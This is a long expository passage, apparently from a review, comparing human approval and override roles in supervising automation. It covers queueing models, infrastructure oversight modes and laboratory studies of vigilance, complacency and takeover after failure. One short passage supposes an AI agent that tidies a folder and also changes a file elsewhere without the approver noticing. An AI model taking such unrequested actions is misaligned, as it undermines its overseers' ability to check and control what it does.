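The approver handles one request a minute on average. Requests arrive at random, and the approver takes them in order. Let *a* be the number arriving per minute and *W* the mean wait in minutes, including the time the approver spends on the request. During a typical wait, *aW* requests arrive, which is also the average number in the system. A new request waits about a minute for each request ahead of it and another for itself, so *W* = *aW* + 1, which gives *W* = 1/(1 − *a*). The approver catches 90 percent of errors, so the loss from the remaining errors is 2.0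 per action.

Actions go ahead unless the overrider objects within 30 seconds. The overrider notices a share *d* of the errors and takes *m* seconds on average to react. If reaction times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of reacting in time is 1 − exp(−30/*m*).

On a calm day, 0.5 requests arrive per minute, *d* is 0.9 and *m* is 10 seconds. The mean wait for approval is 2 minutes, and the overrider stops about 86 percent of errors. Under stress, 0.9 requests arrive per minute, *d* falls to 0.6 and *m* grows to 40 seconds. The mean wait for approval rises to 10 minutes, and the overrider stops only about 32 percent of errors.

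| Condition | Cost of approval per action | Cost of override per action | Cheaper role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2.0 delay + 2.0 errors = 4.0 | 2.9 | Override |
| Stress, approver still catches 90% | 10.0 delay + 2.0 errors = 12.0 | 13.7 | Approval |
| Stress, approver catches only 70% | 10.0 delay + 6.0 errors = 16.0 | 13.7 | Override |

The table leaves out any delay for the overrider. If the system holds each action during the 30-second window, the figure for override rises by 0.5 in every row, but the role with the lower figure stays the same.

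Approval becomes the better role under stress only if the approver still catches more than about 82 percent of errors, the rate at which the two roles produce equal losses. Whether stress favours more human control or less therefore depends on whether the supervisor's accuracy, reaction time or capacity suffers most, and on how much loss each minute of delay causes. If each minute caused 2 units of loss instead of 1, override would produce less loss under stress even with a fully accurate approver.

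If requests arrive at one a minute or faster, the queue never reaches a stable length. At 1.2 requests a minute, it grows by about 12 an hour. The system then needs another rule, such as refusing low-priority requests, however careful the approver is.

The waiting-time formula applies only once the queue has settled, which can take hours at 0.9 requests a minute. A stressful half hour that begins with a short queue would therefore delay the approver's decisions less than the table indicates. Real requests may also arrive in bursts, which the model does not include.

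### Four modes for infrastructure

If the better role depends on conditions, a designer needs a way to match the role to the conditions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes one for critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. It focuses mainly on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, such as those that inspect pipelines or steer ships, and describes four modes of oversight.

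| Mode | Conditions it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | People are too slow to act, and safeguards in the design keep the system safe | Balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | The system is stable, but may misread a physical anomaly | Predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | An error could cause major physical, social or environmental harm | Restoring a service after a failure |
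| Human in command | Events are unexpected and involve political, legal or ethical trade-offs | A large blackout or cyberattack |

Sharma and Pursiainen regard the modes as parts of one system, which may switch between them or use several at once. During a blackout, for example, software could stabilise the surviving part of the grid while engineers approve each reconnection and officials decide which districts get power first.

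Sharma and Pursiainen's reason for keeping people involved is similar to Inagaki's. AI systems cope with variation that resembles their training data, but a crisis can go beyond it. A small fault may spread through connected networks until the situation no longer resembles anything in the records. People can then reinterpret the problem or change the goal. But Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress, too much information and cognitive biases impair human judgment in a crisis, so they don't think either people or AI systems are sufficient alone.

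The scheme is useful for dividing a large operation but less helpful when its criteria conflict over a single action. Suppose a power grid is seconds from collapse, and only cutting off a district that includes a hospital can save it. The lack of time favours full automation, while the possible harm favours human approval. Sharma and Pursiainen list both considerations but give no rule for choosing between them.

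Their advice on transport has a similar problem. They recommend a human on the loop for routine supervision and a human in the loop or in command for emergencies. That makes sense for a ship with engine trouble far from land but little sense for a car half a second from a crash, where Inagaki and Sheridan would let the computer brake. The right role in an emergency depends on how much time is left.

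The scheme is also conceptual, with no measurements of how well each mode performs or what happens when a system switches modes.

### The cost of a changing role

Fixed roles are easy to implement, as Inagaki (2005) concedes in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*. Operators can also practise one role until they know it well, whereas a changing role requires them to learn every version and the rules for switching between them.

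Even a well-trained operator can be wrong about how the machine will behave. Inagaki imagines two conditions that differ only slightly but trigger different behaviour. If the operator believes one holds and the computer detects the other, the machine does something the operator did not expect. A very sensitive trigger could also make control switch back and forth between the person and the machine after small changes in a reading. Some experiments have found that rapid switching harms performance.

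Bainbridge noted that people need time to move from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. She also relayed a warning that operators must know which tasks the computer has taken over, or they face the same confusion as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

Accountability is another reason to prefer fixed roles. When authority moves between a person and a machine within seconds, investigators first have to establish who had it. But even with a clear record, they can blame the wrong party. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to hold operators responsible merely because they had full authority, if they had almost no time to use it.

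A rule for changing roles can be simple enough for pilots to learn in a minute. Inagaki describes a system in combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot responds forcefully, the computer does not intervene, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. Inagaki also suggests that operators could approve such life-saving actions before an emergency arises.

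### Who or what triggers the switch

A machine that changes a person's role must detect when to change it. Inagaki distinguishes three kinds of trigger. The simplest is a critical event, such as a predicted collision, but the same event may overwhelm one operator and not another. A system can instead measure the operator's workload or performance, although the measurements may be too sensitive to brief fluctuations or come after the operator needed help. It can also predict overload from a model of the operator, which works only if the model is good.

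In an early study that Bainbridge describes, the computer took over decisions once one task was waiting if the operator was also steering by hand, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was steering. A similar trigger would be easy to build for the approval queue, since software can count requests. But the better role under stress also depends on whether the approver still catches 90 percent of errors or only 70 percent, which nobody can observe directly during the emergency. A trigger based only on the queue may therefore detect the stress correctly and still assign the wrong role.

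The potential gain from switching roles can also be small. Suppose 10 percent of the actions in the queue example occur under stress and the approver remains accurate. The average cost per action is 3.97 with override throughout and 3.81 with perfect switching to approval under stress. If the detector recognises 80 percent of the stressful cases but also signals stress in 15 percent of the calm ones, the average cost with switching is 3.99, slightly more than with no switching, before counting any confusion from the changes.

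People may also come to rely on the detector. Inagaki tested this with twenty students and a cruise control system that could brake only gently. When the car ahead braked hard, the system gave an alert that they had to brake themselves. After seven trials with correct alerts, the system failed to give one, and the students reacted significantly late because they had stopped judging for themselves whether they needed to brake.

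Letting the operator decide when to switch roles avoids the need for a detector, but an overloaded operator may be unable to make the switch. The engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, pointed out that someone with enough spare capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Operators also may not want to hand work over. Bainbridge quotes an observation that people let the computer assign most of the tasks when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

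Unforeseen events also complicate the case against fixed roles. They may defeat a programmed switch between roles as well as a fixed role, because designers can't write a specific trigger for a change they didn't anticipate. The argument is more favourable to triggers that don't depend on knowing the cause, such as the time remaining before a collision, and to people who can redefine the task when they recognise that something new is happening. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett, an aerospace engineer, criticises most autonomous systems for being unable to recognise their own limits and call for help.

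### Improving the fixed role

Designers may solve the problem without changing anyone's role. In the queue example, approval led to smaller losses than override under stress partly because the overrider had only 30 seconds. Suppose the window is always one minute, and the system holds every action until it closes. The loss per action, including the delay, is then 3.0 for override and 4.0 for approval in calm conditions, and 11.7 and 12.0 under stress. Override with the longer window has the smaller loss in both conditions, so the role can stay fixed. The original reversal was real, but it showed that the 30-second veto window was too short.

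The time allowed for a response could also vary while the role stays the same. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studies this idea for cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. A driver who responds more slowly could get an earlier request.

Another option is for the automation to call for help earlier. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed assistant for power-grid operators that raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. This would give the operator some of the time that Bainbridge's supervisors lacked. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* (Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg), the person and the automation work in parallel throughout, for example with one handling goals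 and the other plans. If the automation can no longer handle a situation alone, it consults someone who is already involved.

An escalation rule can also bring in more people. Suppose a second approver joins whenever the queue gets long, and each takes half of the 0.9 requests arriving per minute. The mean wait falls from 10 minutes to 1.8, and the cost per action falls from 12.0 to 3.8, not counting the second person's time. That is far lower than the cost of either role with one supervisor, and neither approver has to learn a new role.

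This works only if the second approver is free. The neighbouring drone operator can help when a single battery is failing, but not when a light aircraft crosses the survey area, because that operator already has four drones to hold.

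## Laboratory experiments with fixed roles

Whether approval or override works better under stress depends largely on how many errors people catch in each role, which experiments can measure. An ideal experiment would assign some participants to approve actions and others to veto them, give both groups the same task, and test everyone under light and heavy load. Stress would be a reason to switch roles only if it changed which role worked better.

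Most classic experiments test only one role, usually monitoring, so they can show how people fail in that role but not whether the other role would have prevented the failure.

### Approval and override on the same task

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper ran an experiment that came close to the ideal design. Participants supervised up to four simulated drones under manual control, management by consent or management by exception, and the researchers varied the quality of the software's advice. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that management by consent produced the best performance and situation awareness in that study, but that a 2004 follow-up found no difference, so these results are a weak basis for preferring management by consent in general.

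Cummings and Mitchell also point out that both studies applied a single level of automation to steering, navigation and the mission as a whole. Automation might have helped a participant with one of these and hindered them with another, and the overall result would not separate the two effects.

In their own experiment, steering and navigation worked the same way for everyone, and only the mission support varied. Twelve students, officer trainees and serving military personnel each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. They had to keep the drones to a timetable, reroute them around new threats and call off attacks when a message cancelled a target. Three people used each of the four versions of the software.

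| Version | Help with the timetable | Who arms and fires |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of times | The operator |
| Passive | A colour-coded timeline | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them | The operator |
| Super-active | The timeline | The software, unless the operator vetoes the action within a window of up to 30 seconds |

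Each participant completed two half-hour sessions. One contained 7 unexpected events, such as a new target or a system failure. The other contained 13, some of them in groups of two or three within a minute.

Scores were lower in the busier session. The four versions did not differ significantly in the calmer session. In the busier one, people using the active version scored worse than the rest, and the other three versions did not differ significantly from one another. Cummings and Mitchell treat the active version as the closest to management by consent and the super-active version as management by exception. On that reading, the heavier workload hurt performance more when people had to approve actions than when they could override them.

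However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of people's roles. People using all three versions (manual, passive and active) armed and fired the weapons themselves, so those using the active version were not approving attacks that the software had prepared. The active group scored low mainly because they kept asking for permission to postpone strikes, which added to their work. The software highlighted possible busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and under pressure people treated the distant, uncertain predictions as if they were as likely as the near ones. A better display might have removed the problem without changing anyone's role.

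Workload had no statistically significant effect on the ranking of the versions, but with three people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real reversal.

Participants also destroyed targets that a message had cancelled, seven times in the busier session and once in the calmer one. Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busier session and two in the calmer one, so the error rates were roughly 19 and 4 percent. The true rates are uncertain, because a person had a chance to make the mistake only if they had guided the right drone to the cancelled target.

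People with the super-active version made more of these errors than people with the passive or active version, although they did best on questions about what was happening at the time. Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias, in which operators let the software fire without checking it against the latest orders. But people with the manual version also made more of these errors, and they had no automatic firing to rely on. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant. The evidence that the heavier workload did harm is much stronger than the evidence that the veto has any special weakness.

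Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless advise against management by exception where a wrong action would have very serious consequences, as in releasing a weapon, but think it may suit reconnaissance. Their advice depends on how serious an error would be as well as how often people make one.

### Approving an action without seeing the problem

The best evidence on approval comes from airline pilots. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. The pilots had to respond to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions to change altitude, speed or route, and decide whether to allow what the automation proposed. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made them refuse or intervene.

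An earlier paper, Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, explains the kinds of conflict:

- In a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft.
- In an *implementation conflict*, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot does not expect. It may do less than the pilot expected, do more, or do the task in an undesirable way.

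The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

A change of runway shows why extra actions by automation are hard to catch. Olson explains in *Risks of Cockpit Automation* that when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the approach. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. The pilot gets the requested runway, so nothing looks wrong unless the pilot notices that the limits are missing.

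AI agents can create the same problem. Someone who lets an agent tidy a folder may check that the folder is tidy and never notice that the agent also changed a file elsewhere. An approval screen that lists only the requested result would not reveal the other change.

Olson and Sarter attribute the pilots' difficulty to poor feedback from the automation and trouble predicting what it would do. An approver needs a clear expectation of what should happen to compare with the proposal. Without one, they can read every line and still miss the error.

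This differs from automation bias and from routine consent, in which a person presses "accept" with little or no checking. All three can end with the same click, but they need different remedies. A company might reduce routine consent by asking for fewer approvals, but that would not help a pilot who studies a proposal carefully and still cannot tell what the computer will delete.

Olson describes another study in which pilots used a complex flight-planning aid. They often followed its risky suggestions when it had failed to consider where dangerous weather was heading. Olson attributes this to the aid's reasoning being too complex for the pilots to assess, although it looks like automation bias. Bainbridge similarly argues that people cannot properly check a computer whose decisions they don't understand.

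*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, also linked poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and to low trust in the automation. The second link suggests that telling approvers to be suspicious may not be enough. One possible explanation is that pilots who distrust a system use it less and so know less about how it behaves.

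Time pressure makes it harder to form an expectation. Olson cites a research review which found that people making decisions under time pressure use less information or use it more superficially, give more weight to the sources they consider important, and tend to settle on one strategy. A hurried pilot may therefore check the new altitude and skip the rest of the route.

The pilots caught fewer errors when they were short of time, which is directly relevant to choosing a role under stress. But the experiment had no comparison group managing by exception. Pilots in that role would have had to notice the same conflicts without a request for approval to prompt them, so they might have missed even more.

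An approver who misses a conflict often has to deal with the consequences. Olson reports on a 1999 simulator study, apparently this one, in which pilots whose system automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. The aircraft then climbed unexpectedly. Some pilots responded late or looked for a fault in the autopilot, which was following the clearance.

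### Watching for failures

A human on the loop may have nothing to do until something goes wrong. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this kind of work after radar operators began missing signals during long watches. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours and had to report when it occasionally made a double step. They detected fewer double steps as the watch went on, with much of the decline in the first half hour. Researchers have since found similar declines in semi-automated train driving, industrial process control and the detection of computer intrusions.

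Supervisors usually have other work besides monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how this affects monitoring in two experiments with 40 people. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and ran pumps to keep fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, software monitored gauges for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any it missed.

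*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about what appears to be the experiment with all three tasks. Twenty-four adults completed twelve ten-minute blocks, each with sixteen malfunctions. When the software caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected it. Otherwise, the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. Participants knew the software was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

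For half the participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5 percent) or 9 of 16 (56 percent). For the other half, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

People whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose software alternated in reliability. The difference emerged within about 20 minutes. After the fourth block, the alternating group was catching more than 80 percent of the missed malfunctions, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The groups did not differ significantly on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the people who monitored well had not neglected their other work.

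Monitoring was about as poor when the machine's reliability was constant at 56 percent as when it was constant at 87.5 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the usual idea that complacency comes from reliability. The researchers had predicted that constant reliability would lead to poor monitoring, reasoning that people form an early opinion of a machine and stop revising it when the machine keeps behaving the same way. If so, supervisors may check too little even when they have seen the machine fail often.

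Parasuraman's participants monitored very well when they had no other task, and changes in reliability then did not affect their performance. They worked in half-hour sessions and saw a malfunction more than once a minute. Mackworth's watchers worked for two hours at a stretch and waited for rare signals, which would explain why his result seems to conflict with this one, so having only one task does not guarantee attention over a long, quiet shift.

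A later experiment with twelve people moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, but those with constantly reliable software still monitored it poorly.

Overall results can be good even when monitoring is poor. Suppose one supervisor works with the software that finds 87.5 percent of malfunctions and catches half of what it misses. Together they find about 94 percent. A second supervisor works with the alternating software, which finds only 72 percent on average, and reaches about the same total by catching 80 percent of what it misses. If the software stops working completely and neither supervisor changes their behaviour, the first finds 50 percent of malfunctions and the second finds 80 percent. Good results in normal operation can therefore hide how much a supervisor would miss if the software failed.

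The researchers tested such a breakdown by switching the software off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with software of constant reliability began to catch more malfunctions, but still caught fewer than the other group.

The on-the-loop role here differs from a veto. The software failed by doing nothing, so it had no action to announce. A countdown before each action can alert a supervisor to a bad action, but not to a malfunction the software has not detected.

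A supervisor who does notice a developing problem must still decide when to step in. An air traffic controller who intervenes early may disrupt a flight that would have been safe, but one who waits until the danger is clear may have too little time to fix it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this the dilemma of management by exception. They studied it with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, who learned the rules of a proposed system that would give aircraft more freedom to choose their own paths. A late override can therefore come from a reasonable wish for more evidence, even if the controller has been paying attention.

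### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. After the program failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide what to do and had lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from making decisions to watching a program make them.

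Endsley and Kaber then compared the ten levels of their four-function scale. Kaber and Endsley describe what appears to be the same experiment in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They gained points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students or the computer had to choose among them.

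Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work manually for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked questions to measure situation awareness.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped carry out choices they had made themselves, but only while the automation worked. Taking people out of the implementation step made them worse at recovering when the automation failed.

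Two levels near the bottom of the scale differ in who carries out the choices. Under *batch processing*, the person selects boxes in advance and the computer works through the queue. Under *action support*, the person and the computer carry out each choice together. Both worked well in normal operation. But after a failure, people recovered more slowly and then dealt with fewer boxes if they had been using batch processing than if they had been using levels that kept them involved in implementation. Kaber and Endsley think that people who were planning the queue were thinking about future boxes and paid too little attention to what was happening at the time.

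Batch processing was among the best levels of automation before a failure and among the worst during recovery. The ranking of arrangements can therefore change when a machine fails, and the case against fixed roles depends on such changes. But action support seems to have avoided much of this decline without any change of role, so a designer who expected failures could choose it at the start and keep it.

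The results also suggest that more automation does not always make a takeover harder. Recovery was poor in batch processing, even though the person still devises the strategy and makes every choice. It was also poor at level 8, *automated decision making*, in which the computer selects an option and carries it out. Both levels used a queue of work planned in advance.

Situation awareness did not predict recovery in a simple way. Students understood the state of the task better at several levels of automation where the computer helped select options or selected them alone, including automated decision making, probably because they had less to do. A person may understand the current priorities and still be slow to start working by hand.

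Even when nothing had failed, more human involvement did not always help. Performance was significantly worse when students and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that working jointly overloaded the students.

Kaber, Onal and Endsley later compared levels of automation for a telerobot, a remotely controlled robot. Cummings and Mitchell cite this work as finding that higher levels generally reduce workload in routine operation. Lower workload is valuable, but it is not a good measure of how well the operator can take over when something goes wrong.

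### How much stress the experiments applied

The experimenters varied workload, time pressure and reliability, but rarely all of them in the same experiment.

| Experiment | What changed | Main effect | Did the best arrangement change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | 7 or 13 unexpected events in half an hour | Lower scores and more wrong targets when busy | No significant sign of it, with three people per version |
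| Olson and Sarter | Time pressure | More missed conflicts | Not tested, because all the pilots managed by consent |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Constant or alternating reliability, with one task or several | Poor monitoring with constant reliability and several tasks | Not tested, because everyone monitored |
| Kaber and Endsley | Automation working or failed | Slower recovery at levels with advance queues | Yes for batch processing, but not clearly for action support |

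In these experiments, people's accuracy in a role changed with conditions, so a designer cannot assume that a success rate from a calm test will hold in an emergency. None of the experiments showed approval working better than override under one load and worse under another.

The number of machines can matter more than the pace of events. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, with new targets arriving every two or four minutes. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both arrival rates. This suggests that limiting the number of machines a person supervises is a simple alternative to changing their role, though the right limit will depend on the task.

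People also adapt on their own. When the busier session overwhelmed one of Cummings and Mitchell's participants, he concentrated on two of his four drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four at once, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Two people are too few to show which strategy is generally better. But both were officially responsible for four drones, and the first had in effect stopped supervising some of his for part of the session. A supervisor's actual work may therefore change greatly while the role's label stays the same.

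### Volunteers, practice and the rate of failure

Apart from the airline pilots and the participants in Dekker and Woods's study, most of these supervisors were new to the work. Parasuraman's participants had ten minutes of manual practice, and Cummings and Mitchell trained theirs for between 90 minutes and two hours. Experienced operators might handle a sudden takeover better because they recognise the problem sooner, but they might also be more complacent after years in which the automation rarely failed. The airline pilots' results show that professional experience does not prevent people from approving a bad action.

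Short experiments cannot measure the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. A student who learned a task that morning has no expertise to lose, and an expert's skills do not fade in half an hour. Simulations also cannot reproduce the consequences of a mistake. Cummings and Mitchell offered a 50-dollar prize for the best performance, which may encourage effort but does not replicate responsibility for real weapons.

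Failures were also far more common in the laboratory than in most real work. Parasuraman's most reliable software left two malfunctions every ten minutes for the person to catch, and the least reliable left seven. Kaber and Endsley's automation failed three times in ten minutes, and every descent in Olson and Sarter's experiment contained a conflict. By comparison, AIN reported that airline crews aborted only about one in 3,000 take-offs.

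Frequent failures probably make supervisors more alert, because they soon learn to expect another. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much people miss when a machine works correctly for months. A student who faces three failures in ten minutes may also have more recent practice at taking over than a real operator, such as a pilot who meets a particular failure for the first time in an emergency.

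## Pooled results and realistic simulators

Any one of these experiments could be misleading, because most were small and each used its own task. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments to find out whether the amount of automation predicts how people perform. These included Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment and Endsley and Kaber's comparison of ten levels of automation.

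### Ranking the automation

Onnasch and her colleagues compared systems by *degree of automation*, which combines the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues' model with the levels within each stage. A system has a higher degree if it automates more stages, later stages, or the same stage more fully. For example, drone software that estimates battery life and proposes a route has a higher degree than software that only makes the estimate. These rules can't rank full automation of an early stage against partial automation of a later one, but none of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

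For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by people's results. Two versions tied on a result unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two rankings agree. A tau of 1 means that results always improve with more automation, and −1 means that they always get worse.

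Suppose an experiment compares three versions, and only the most automated one is significantly better than the others. Of the three pairs, two agree with the ranking by automation and one is a tie. With the usual adjustment for ties, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. It would be the same whether the best version was twice as good as the others or only slightly better. The researchers used ranks because few of the original papers reported the size of their effects.

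When an experiment was too small to detect a difference, this method counts the difference as zero. For instance, Cummings and Mitchell's very small experiment counted as a zero for routine performance in the pooled results.

The table gives the average tau for the main outcomes.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | What happened with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
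| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but not reliably |

The benefit in routine work is the best-supported result. For the other outcomes, the researchers used one-sided tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, only the routine benefit would have passed the usual 5 percent threshold. The workload results were also mixed. Six experiments found less workload with more automation, two found more, and four found no relation.

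A rank correlation can detect only a general rise or fall. Participants in Endsley and Kaber's experiment recovered poorly at levels of automation near both ends of the scale, so the rank correlation (tau) between level and performance after a failure was only 0.03. A designer who read only that number would conclude that the level made no difference to recovery.

The figure for situation awareness has another weakness. Some experiments measured awareness by asking people questions, but the figure also includes certain mistakes counted as signs of low awareness, such as failing to respond when the software missed a problem. Because that mistake is itself a poor response to a failure, some of the apparent connection between low awareness and poor handling of failures may come from the definition.

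### The lumberjack effect

The pooled results suggest that more automation helps while it works, but that performance suffers more when it fails. The researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, since a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with software that helps surgeons keep track of where they are in a patient's body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate, and reduce their workload. But if it gives a wrong answer, they should do worse than they would after an error by a less automated one.

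The trade-off looked steepest at the boundary in the four-stage model between software that analyses a situation and software that selects an action. Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep the awareness they need to take over. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

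The −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the values for individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. The explanation is plausible, but it needs support from other laboratories and other tasks.

Even if the trade-off were dependable, a designer could not use it alone to decide how much to automate. Suppose a higher degree of automation saves one minute on every routine task but adds an hour whenever the automation fails. It saves time overall if it fails in fewer than one task in 61. If each failure adds only two minutes, it saves time if it fails in fewer than one task in three. Both cases could have the same tau, so the designer would need the actual times and the failure rate.

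### The participants who were not students

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the pool says little about skilled work. By their count, only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and those four show little of the pattern:

| Experiment | Participants | Tau for routine performance | Tau after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military personnel working outside their speciality | −0.82 | Not measured |
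| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Military personnel | 0 | Not measured |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots | 1 | Not measured |

The average tau for routine performance is about 0.05 in these four experiments and about 0.66 in the other twelve that measured it. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that nobody has shown it holds for complex work.

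The four experiments are also a weak sample. Cummings and Mitchell's participants included students as well as military personnel. Calhoun and colleagues had only six participants, so a null or reversed result might not recur in a larger group. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured what happened after a breakdown. The table is therefore stronger evidence against assuming a benefit in routine operation than against the lumberjack effect's main warning, which is about breakdowns.

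Onnasch and her colleagues checked whether experts and novices differed and found no sign that they did. But only one study of breakdowns in the pool used experts, so they could hardly have detected a difference. Wickens and colleagues later conceded that the lack of data on real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback, and explained that little such data existed at the time.

### Nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator

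Jamieson and Skraaning looked for such data in old experiments on the control of nuclear power plants, mostly from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) reports their findings from reanalysing four of these experiments.

In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. A process expert watched each crew and pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to have lost track. The researchers combined these signals with performance scores, logs and interviews to identify 17 probable out-of-the-loop episodes. After experts examined the episodes, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the loss of performance expected in this setting was absent. But the experiment did not vary the level of automation, so it can't show whether less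 automation would have been better.

A 1998 experiment raised doubts about whether anyone can assign a level of automation to real work. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how often and how long the plant's automatic devices were active, and how much the operators did by hand. None of their formulas matched the experts' judgment, and they could justify almost any classification by choosing a suitable formula. According to the 2013 report by a US aviation working group, the airlines that abandoned rigid level definitions had met a similar difficulty in operation. These difficulties concern how to apply the levels, which might still predict something once people agree how to apply them.

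The other two experiments tested software that guides operators through written procedures. In one, which used a simulator from the French power company EDF, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures in routine conditions, but the degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or their handling of failures. Most participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone, and using the software was optional.

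The last experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning published separately, is the strongest. Eight crews of licensed operators ran tests of a plant's pressure relief system in a full-scale simulator. Each crew did this once by hand and once with each of three increasingly automated versions of the procedure software. During each test, a valve failed to close, and the crew had to notice and deal with it.

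Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found none of the expected effects on workload or on how well the crews handled the fault. But the operators did report more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the software with more automation, as predicted.

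### What counted as a failure

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve failed while the procedure software kept working as designed. Software that helps a crew manage faults could well make them better at finding a stuck valve, but that would not show how they would cope if the software itself skipped a step or gave wrong advice.

Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have been unsure how to classify the result. Their 2018 table lists the finding of no effect in the column for routine performance and leaves the column for breakdowns blank. The 2020 article describes what appears to be the same finding as performance under failure, and says the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Wickens and colleagues point out that without such a measure, nobody can tell whether automation improved routine work at the expense of something else.

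A supervisor has to deal both with problems outside the software, such as the light aircraft in the wildfire survey, and with failures of the automation itself, such as a misjudged battery. The nuclear experiment is useful evidence about outside problems and gives some reason to think that more automation need not make people worse at handling them, but it provides little evidence about automation failures.

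The awareness result is also open to doubt. After each scenario, the operators said which plant readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues note that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators may also have worked out by the end of a scenario what they had missed earlier. The measure probably captures some of the operators' understanding, but not the awareness they would need when a failure occurs.

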